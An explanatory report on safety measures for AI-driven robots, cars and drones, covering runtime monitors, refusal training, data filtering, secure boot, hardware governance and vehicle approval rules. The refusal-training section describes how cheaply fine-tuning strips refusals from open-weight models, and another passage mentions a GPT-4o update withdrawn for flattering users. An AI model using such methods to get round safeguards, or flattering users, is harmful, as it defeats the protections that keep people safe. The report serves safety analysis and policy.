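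With 95% confidence, fourteen successes rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so the case for Guardrails rests mainly on its mathematics, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The flights are good evidence that these simplifications do little harm in practice, but weaker evidence about how well Guardrails would work with an AI pilot. The software treats commands from a person and a model the same way, but a faulty model might change its commands faster than a person can move a stick. Singletary and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h stopped before it crossed a virtual fence.

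### Keeping a robot away from people

In a factory, the usual limit is the distance between a robot and a worker. The robot has to stop before the two can meet, even if the worker keeps walking towards it:

*distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins*

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. If it slows steadily, it averages half its starting speed while braking, so the braking distance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3, or 0.15 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same approximation. The table compares this robot with one whose slower chip raises the reaction time to 0.4 seconds.

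| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before margins | 0.89 m | 1.67 m |

The margins allow for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* uses 0.33 metres for these margins in its example, which would bring the totals here to 1.2 and 2.0 metres.

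The extra 0.3 seconds is a realistic delay, since a small vision-language model takes about that long to give a ten-token answer on Rockchip's newest accelerator. To keep the original distance with the slower chip, the robot would have to slow from 1.0 m/s to about 0.27 m/s. Alternatively, the factory could detect people with a laser scanner, which doesn't need the model, so the model's delay would no longer affect the distance. If worn brakes doubled the stopping time of the faster robot, its distance would grow from 0.89 to 1.52 metres.

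The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The current standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025), includes most of that specification and covers the separation distance in Annex L, which is binding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as fully absorbed. Researchers were still using the same terms in 2026, but a company designing a real robot cell should work from Annex L because research papers often simplify the braking term. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from a related standard, ISO 13855, which uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

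A safety monitor can slow a robot before it needs to stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows as a person crosses the warning field and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.2 metres and the warning field at 2.2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 metres away.

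Stopping for people can greatly reduce a robot's output. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a robot arm working for just over four hours beside a person, based on recorded human movements. With standard monitoring, which assumed the person moved at a constant 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a filter that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path.

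The slowdown was much smaller in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), where a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time compared with never stopping. The difference probably depends mostly on how often people come close.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the model's input differs from its training data. When a detector trained on summer roads processes an image of a snowy one, its activations often take unusual values. A second program can score how unusual the activations are for each image and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

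*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a common way to choose the threshold. Engineers score a set of ordinary pictures, decide what share of false alarms they will accept, and calculate:

*rank of the threshold = (number of pictures + 1) × (1 − accepted share of false alarms)*

To limit false alarms to about 1% of new ordinary pictures, a monitor calibrated on 999 such pictures sets its threshold at the 990th lowest score. At 30 frames a second, that still produces a false alarm about every three seconds, which is too often for a car to brake each time. The calculation gives no limit on how many dangerous pictures the program misses, and the 1% figure becomes unreliable when conditions change or successive frames look alike.

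Catching most failures can require a great many false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors that watch a 3D object detector's activations for signs that it is failing. Its best version gave these results:

| Detector failures missed | False alarms when the detector was working |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 76% |

To miss only 1% of failures, every version of the monitor had to raise false alarms more than 90% of the time. If the detector fails in 10 out of 1,000 cases, a monitor set to miss 10% of failures catches nine of them and raises about 636 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 70 is then real, and a car that stopped at every alarm would stop in almost two-thirds of cases.

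Robots that repeat a known task are an easier case. *RAPT* (2026) monitors humanoid robots for unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, with false alarms held to 0.5% of episodes, it detected 34 percentage points more of the unfamiliar episodes than the strongest alternative. At that rate, a robot that performs 200 episodes a day would stop needlessly about once a day, which a factory could accept. Several alternatives distinguished familiar from unfamiliar episodes reasonably well overall but did badly when false alarms had to be this rare.

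Computing speed is less of a problem. RAPT takes 1.63 milliseconds per step, well within the 20 milliseconds available to the robot's controller. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) used distillation to shrink a monitor and timed it on a Jetson Nano. But compression can change which inputs raise an alarm, so a maker has to measure missed detections and false alarms on the finished device.

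With error rates like TRIM's, an alarm is a better reason to slow down or call an operator than to make an emergency stop. An alarm also shows only that an input is unusual, and the model may still handle it correctly. The model can also be wrong with high confidence about an ordinary image.

### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce limits on distance, speed or position because sensors measure these directly, but it can't check whether the model has identified an object correctly. Suppose a monitor keeps a self-targeting drone within a ten-kilometre square. If the detector mistakes a bus inside the square for a military truck, the monitor allows the attack because the drone's position, speed and height are all within their limits.

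Sometimes a designer can avoid the need for identification. A monitor could stop the parcel drone from lowering its line whenever a heat sensor detects anything warm below. The company would lose some deliveries, but the monitor wouldn't have to tell a child from a dog. This approach doesn't work for a weapon, because a weapon is meant to approach certain objects and the danger is that it will choose the wrong one.

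A second detector can make the same mistakes as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the simplex design to perception, recommends reducing that risk by using different algorithms or types of sensor for the two detectors.

Even a distance monitor fails if it relies on the model's own measurements. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the example of a mobile robot whose camera is knocked out of position, so an obstacle seems farther away than it is. The planning software chooses a path that passes too close, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate accepts it. A proximity sensor mounted elsewhere could still stop the robot in time. The delivery drone's monitor in the earlier example works because the rangefinder doesn't depend on the camera.

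### Machines that cannot simply stop

A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop safely almost anywhere, but many machines can't. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs out, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. The recovery turn that Singletary and colleagues used needs room:

*turning radius = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the bank angle)*

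A monitor that turns an aircraft away from a boundary directly ahead has to act at least one turn radius before the boundary, and earlier if the aircraft takes time to roll into the turn. The radius is about 41 metres for a small aircraft at 20 m/s and a 45-degree bank, and about 2.4 kilometres for a jet at 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank.

Walking robots are even harder to stop safely, because a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Its stopping time also depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases the separation distance between robot and person on the longest measured stop, and doesn't claim the distance is certified.

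CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of the robot-cell standard, excludes military and airborne robots, robots used among the public, and the movement of robots on mobile platforms. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the latest edition of ISO 13855, adds a way to calculate changing distances for mobile machines, but the robot-cell standard still refers to the 2010 edition.

### Removing the monitor

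An owner whose robot keeps stopping has a reason to shorten the protective distance or switch the monitor off. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot-cell standard requires checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes. A checksum is a number calculated from the settings, so if someone alters them, the stored number no longer matches. These measures should stop a supervisor from quietly changing a distance to meet a production target, but they won't stop an owner who replaces the controller or wires the motors directly to the model's output.

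Legal duties give a compliant manufacturer good reason to fit a monitor and make it hard to remove. A workshop building attack drones can leave the monitor out, or fit one only to keep the drone from hitting the ground too early. It has no reason to add one that stops the drone near people.

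## Safeguards built into the model and the device

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a manufacturer can lock a device to run only approved software. How long these safeguards last depends on who can change them. A company that runs a chatbot in its own data centre keeps the model's parameters private, but a drone that runs a model on board stores the parameters on hardware its owner holds.

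### Refusal training

Developers usually add refusals late in training, when the model has already learned most of what it knows. They pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with normal answers, then adjust the parameters until the model treats the two kinds of request differently. The knowledge behind the refused answers mostly stays in the network. Anyone who holds the parameters can therefore fine-tune the model, or continue its training, with examples that reward the opposite behaviour.

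Removing a model's refusals costs very little. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of models that run on personal hardware, cites researchers who removed nearly all refusals from models with up to 70 billion parameters for under $200, while the models' scores on standard tests hardly changed. Keeping the parameters secret isn't a complete defence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that weakened a model's refusals for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service. Kadadekar found that compression can also weaken refusals by accident.

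Some companies add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running the model on their own hardware can switch it off. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make that fine-tuning expensive.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

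A developer can make that work harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

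The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Those 10,000 steps used 300 million tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

*6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations*

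That is about seven times the computing power needed to train a small detector from scratch, and less than a thousandth of what the language model's original training used. It would deter a casual user, but a state could supply many times as much.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets from a prompt or search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can give lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

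Small models may benefit less from data filtering than large ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning better. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), larger models also needed more text to regain the missing ability, but fine-tuning restored it at every size up to 3 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the opposite trend when it measures the attacker's effort as a share of the original training. Filtering still held up better in that paper than unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the best filter took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning.

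### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, then tested how well the model exploited real software flaws.

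| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking test |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score 57 points above K3's, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain. One likely reason is that general programming skill is enough for much of the test. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for data filtering, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

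The timing of the cuts may also matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added, so the company probably filtered only the later training data. If so, the model would retain anything K3 had already learned about hacking. The good results in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering the data from the start. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

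Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a drone. Its nearly 3 trillion parameters would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. Somebody could still distil it into a smaller model that fits on an edge module.

### Why neither safeguard suits a detector

An image detector can't refuse a request because it never receives one, and it can't determine from a picture whether the machine will brake for a truck or fly into it. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that whether a use of computing is malicious usually depends on what someone does with the result.

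Removing training data doesn't help much either. A car needs to recognise people and trucks, which an attack drone also looks for. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) notes that a system built to protect civilian airspace from drones could be directed at any airborne target. A developer could leave out images of tanks and artillery, which few civilian products need to detect, but a workshop with its own pictures could quickly add them back.

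These safeguards make more sense for models that take spoken instructions. A robot-control model could learn to refuse to swing a tool at a person. A maker who sells a finished robot could also keep the owner from replacing the model, though this depends on the device.

### Secure boot and signed models

Secure boot stops a device from starting with software that its maker hasn't approved. The maker creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. For each file, the maker calculates a hash, which is a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs the hash with the private key. The device uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the file, its hash no longer matches the signed one, and the device doesn't load it.

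The first check has to run from code that nobody can rewrite. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how a Jetson starts with code built into the chip. That code uses keys in write-once fuses to check the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The fuse-based checks end with the bootloader, which then has to check the core of the operating system. The core in turn has to check what it loads.

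The AI model comes near the end of this chain. Unless the maker extends the checks that far, a device can start its approved software and then load any model it finds in storage. To prevent this, the maker can sign the installed model and have the device check the signature before each start. At 200 megabytes a second, the check takes 15 milliseconds for a 3-megabyte detector and ten seconds for a 2-gigabyte language model.

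A signed model also lets an inspector confirm that a drone carries the exact file that was tested, provided the testers recorded its hash. But the signature shows only who approved the model, so a signed model can still fail to detect people at dusk.

### Encrypted storage and attestation

Encryption scrambles the stored files so that a thief can't copy the model by reading the storage on another computer. According to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*, Orin modules can encrypt a whole disk, and a protected program on the module supplies the passphrase at start-up. Hostile makers can also use encryption to hide their code from investigators. Ukrainian investigators could read the code in the Zaporizhzhia module only because it wasn't encrypted.

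Attestation lets a device prove to somebody else what it is running. Suppose a delivery company wants to check one of its drones before take-off:

1. The company's server sends the drone a random number.
2. A protected part of the drone's computer collects the hashes of the software that it recorded during start-up, including the model's.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a key that never leaves the device.
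4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.

The random number stops a drone from reusing an old answer. If the hashes don't match, the server can refuse to clear the flight. But someone has to request attestation, and the drone has to be online to respond. Attestation also covers only what the device measured, so if the maker left the model out of step 2, the drone could pass with the wrong model.

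### What cheap chips support

Many inexpensive chips can do at least part of this, but device makers usually have to enable it themselves. NVIDIA added attestation to the Jetson's software through a firmware TPM, a program that does the work of a standard security chip. Texas Instruments' *Linux SDK for AM62L* covers secure boot and encrypted files on a low-cost processor for industrial products.

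| Chip or module | Protection available | When sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Orin | Secure boot, disk encryption, attestation | Off until the maker sets it up |
| Texas Instruments AM62L | Secure boot, encrypted files | Off until the maker adds its keys |
| Rockchip RK3568 | Secure boot, encryption circuits | Off until the maker adds its keys |
| Analog Devices MAX78000 | Secure boot on some versions, encryption circuits | Depends on the version |
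| Kendryte K210 | Encryption and hashing circuits | Off; no standard attestation |

Chip sellers have good reasons to leave secure boot off. Students and developers want to run their own software, and a mistake with write-once fuses can permanently ruin a module. On Nvidia's Jetson modules, the device maker has to generate the keys, burn the fuses and sign the software. A maker who skips these steps may find them hard to do later. In *Jetson AGX Orin (R36.3)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a team that knew how to turn on secure boot over a cable asked whether it could do so remotely, because its devices were already in the field and it couldn't bring them back.

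Secure boot lets whoever holds the keys control which software a device runs. A carmaker can use it to stop an owner from replacing the braking model, and a regulator can require the carmaker to do so. But a workshop that builds attack drones can burn its own keys into the same chip, so that the drone runs only the workshop's software. Nvidia could in theory sell modules that accept only models it has signed, but it would then have to approve every customer's product, and hostile makers could switch to another chip.

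The protection is also weaker when an attacker has physical possession of the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that security designed for data centres may not carry over to small devices. Researchers keep finding flaws in the protected areas of embedded chips.

### Remote identification and geographic limits for drones

Remote identification works like a number plate that the drone transmits by radio. Under US rules, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identifier, their position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. They send this about once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a registered owner.

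A drone's identification broadcast helps the police find a careless pilot near an airport, though it doesn't stop the flight. American rules don't require a cryptographic signature on the broadcast, so whoever receives it can't be sure it is genuine. A hostile maker can also leave the transmitter out of the drone.

Geofences limit where a drone can fly. The drone uses satellite navigation to find its position on a stored map, and it will not take off inside a closed zone or fly past the edge of one. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, built geofences into its drones for more than a decade, although US law never required them.

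In January 2025 DJI ended its enforced no-fly zones in the United States. Its app now shows official airspace data and warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI argued that the pilot should be responsible for the flight and that remote identification had given the authorities a way to enforce the rules. It also said that the old system had delayed emergency services, which sometimes needed the company's permission to fly. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe.

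Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was substantial evidence that the automatic limits had made aviation safer. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace rules. Other critics objected to the timing, because a drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles a few days earlier. DJI's limits were still on then, which suggests that they didn't stop every dangerous flight.

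The critics have the better argument about careless pilots. A warning helps only if the pilot reads and obeys it, while an enforced limit works even if the pilot does neither. DJI could have kept the limits around airports and given emergency services a faster way to unlock them. The change matters much less against hostile users. Soldiers in Ukraine have flown DJI drones with altered software, and a drone built from parts has a geofence only if the builder adds one.

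### Hardware guarantees designed for data centres

Some researchers want AI chips to have built-in limits that owners can't remove. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Most are for data-centre chips, and several would be much less useful in a drone.

An offline licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari describes a proposal in which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. This would cripple a data centre, but a Jetson AGX Orin could still run a small detector. It does about 137 trillion operations a second on dense networks, and 1% of that is about 1.4 trillion.

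A smaller slowdown has the same weakness. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated ways to restrict a data-centre processor's memory system while it runs. These methods could slow language-model workloads by up to 80% with very little extra circuitry. A similar cut would still leave the AGX Orin with about 90 times the computing power a small detector needs, so a licence would have to stop such a chip completely.

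The circuitry for licensing a chip needn't be expensive. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small locks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the locks would take up at most 0.5% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 and about 2.4% of those in its Orin. A cheaper chip could have fewer locks. Delivering new licences to a machine with no connection would be harder, and a missed renewal could stop a factory or ground an ambulance service's drones.

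A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The answer can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip between a server and a chip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This timing check could show that the chip hasn't been moved to another continent, but it can't distinguish a farm from a front line 50 kilometres away. It also can't be used on a drone without a radio link.

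Metering counts the operations a chip performs, which could reveal an undeclared training run but almost nothing about a detector. At 0.3 trillion operations a second, a drone running day and night for a year performs about 10¹⁹ operations. It would take about a million such drones to reach the EU's threshold for a single large model, 10²⁵. The count would also be the same whether the drone was filming or attacking.

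| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | On cheap on-device chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences that can stop a chip | Needs research | Possible in new, connected products |
| Location checks by delay | Near-term | Only for connected devices, and very coarse |
| Metering | Needs research | Possible, but says little about use |
| Register of individual chips | Near-term | Impractical for millions of cheap chips |

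Attestation carries over to small devices best of these mechanisms, because some modules already support it. A carmaker or delivery company could use it to check its own fleet, and could add a licence that grounds a stolen drone. Both work only if the manufacturer is willing to install them.

To bind hostile makers, a limit would have to be in nearly every chip they could buy. This is at least conceivable for advanced chips, because Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Mature-node chips come from many more factories, and about a third of the supply comes from China. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Chips already in use would stay unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie think it would be impractical to recall consumer graphics processors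 for this purpose and would probably exempt them. A recall would be even less practical for chips that cost less than the postage to return them.

Aarne and Petrie consider hardware guarantees for military drones, such as proof that a drone needs a human decision before it attacks, but they call the idea "still quite speculative". Inspectors would need a technical way to test the guarantee, and the owner would have to be unable to swap in an unrestricted chip when war begins. Two states that both want such an agreement might still find these proofs useful in peacetime, since each could respond if the other stopped providing them.

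### Updates and devices that never reconnect

A maker that discovers a fault in an installed model needs a safe way to replace it. The maker signs the new version and sends it to the device, which checks the signature, saves the new version beside the old one and restarts. If the new version fails to start or fails a self-test, the device goes back to the old one. Without a spare copy, a power cut during the update could leave the machine unusable.

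Letting a device return to an old version also creates a risk. The old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring back a fault that the maker has fixed. NVIDIA's Jetson documentation describes rollback protection that blocks such downgrades. The device records the lowest version it may run, and the maker raises that number only after the new version has proved reliable. If the maker raises it too early, devices can't return to the old version when the new one turns out to be worse.

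A cautious maker updates a few machines first. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots and runs a new model on 1,000 of them for three days. If no faults occur in those 3,000 robot-days, the company can be 95% confident that the new model's fault rate is below one per 1,000 robot-days, provided faults are independent. That could still mean nearly 100 faults a day across the fleet, so the next group should be larger and work in different conditions.

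Some devices never get the update. A factory may keep its robots off the internet for security, and a drone may sit unused for two years. If 5% of the 100,000 robots never reconnect, 5,000 keep the fault. The maker can offer updates on a memory stick or send a technician, but it has to know where the machines are.

The maker can also give the software an expiry date, so that a parcel drone won't take off if it hasn't checked for updates in 90 days. This works because the drone is safe on the ground. If stopping the machine would be dangerous, as with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding, the maker could limit its speed or show a warning instead. Somebody also has to keep the signing key and produce patches for as long as the machines are in use, which in a factory can be 20 years. Cybersecurity law obliges some makers to provide updates, but a company that has closed can't sign them.

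A developer has even less control over a model it has published. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside tests found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month. Drones built with a published model will get a correction only if their maker looks for one, tests it on its own chip and sends it to customers.

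## Approval rules for vehicles, civil drones and industrial machines

Under product approval, a company may not sell or operate a machine until someone has accepted evidence that it is safe enough, and an authority can later withdraw permission. An official or an accredited laboratory sometimes judges the evidence, but often the company does so itself and signs a declaration, risking fines and recalls if the declaration is false.

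Approval rules depend on what a machine does, so they apply even to machines whose chips fall below every export threshold. A car's emergency braking has to pass the same test whether its detector runs on a 28 nm chip or an 8 nm one. A Jetson module or a downloaded detector needs no safety approval of its own, because it can't hurt anyone until it is part of a machine.

### Type approval and self-certification

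EU countries use type approval, in which an authority tests a new car model and certifies it before the maker may sell it. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars already on sale and order recalls.

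Manufacturers can self-certify only against an existing standard, and the US has no federal standard for automated driving. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the agency is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027 on possible chapters for the guidance, including one on roadworks. States decide which driverless cars may use their roads.

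California issues autonomous vehicle permits in stages. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

Those minimums prove little by themselves. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that a car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers average one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. The mileage screens out cars that plainly don't work, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to judge the rest from other evidence. The DMV can also grant permission one area at a time. In November 2025 it let Waymo expand from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles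 to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News Los Angeles' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's certificates. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical requirements but takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT. The law firm Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't do that.

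Regulation 185 will probably take effect on 30 January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, after which the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected date of about a month after the vote, but the notice is the better guide because it is the legal document.

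A carmaker seeking approval must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, and test the car on tracks, on roads and in simulation. It must also fit a data recorder and report safety problems after sale. The car has to drive at least as well as a competent human, but the rules set no numerical threshold for this. Sidley quotes a requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

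The lack of a number is deliberate. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This makes sense because no affordable test drive can prove a low death rate, and a company can tune its software to a fixed set of test scenarios. However, approval then depends heavily on who reads the safety case. Two competent authorities could disagree about whether the same evidence shows a reasonable risk, yet a certificate from either is valid in the other's country. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also apply to authorities that merely receive a certificate, and the British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

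The text also contains requirements that have no matching assessment, and vice versa, which the UK listed in October 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

Monitoring after sale works best if it catches trouble before anyone gets hurt. A European Commission presentation that GlobalAutoRegs summarises reports tests of two simple warning signs on data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so a regulator would have to check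 that the same signs work when software is driving.

### Machine learning in a car's safety case

The UN rules don't mandate any particular technology, so a neural network must meet the same requirements as handwritten code. Carmakers have to work out for themselves how to argue that a network is safe, with some help from industry standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle.

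ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. The carmaker starts with a vehicle hazard, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and sets requirements for the model and its training data to prevent it. The carmaker then looks for ways the model could fall short, tests for them, builds a safety argument and watches for new problems on the road. The document is a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. It is voluntary and lets the carmaker set the pass mark, as the AMLAS method does.

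Some newer cars use an end-to-end system, in which a single model does the whole job from camera image to driving decision, so engineers can't test the detector and the planner separately. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems adapt well to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it warned that engineers have trouble seeing how the model reaches a decision, reproducing a failure or finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems before amending the rules.

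The Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages AI, including its data, development, testing and model changes. The company would then not need a new approval for each model update, so carmakers could fix faults quickly. However, the authority would be relying on the company's process, which would catch changes caused by quantisation only if it required testing every installed model.

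### China's mandatory standards

China relies more on fixed tests. A new standard, GB 47955-2026, will apply from 1 January 2027 to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China have such a system and more than 30% have one that can follow a navigation route.

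Testers in China will assess combined driver-assistance systems through track tests, road trials and a document review, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The UN has had rules for these systems since September 2024, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The Chinese ministry describes its standard as more detailed than the UN's, particularly on driver monitoring, with extra track scenarios that have their own pass conditions, in a statement republished in 东方财富网's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

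A second standard, GB 44721-2026, covers cars that drive themselves for all or part of a journey and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that these cars must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Assessors will review the company's safety management and documents, and an outside laboratory will then run confirmatory tests. China's delegate told the UN forum that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

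In China, a mandatory standard will apply to automatic emergency braking on light vehicles from 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. Pass conditions make it easier for an official to refuse a bad car because they leave less to argue about. But a model can do well in the listed scenarios and badly in one that nobody listed, which is presumably why China also asks for road trials and documents.

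### California's freeway ban

Waymo lost part of its permission in November 2026 without injuring anyone.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars that could drive past ramp closures into construction sites |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
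| 17 November | The DMV announces the ban, and Waymo confirms a wider freeway pause |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Two incidents led California to ban Waymo from freeways, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV changed the permits for both Waymo's paid service and its driverless testing.

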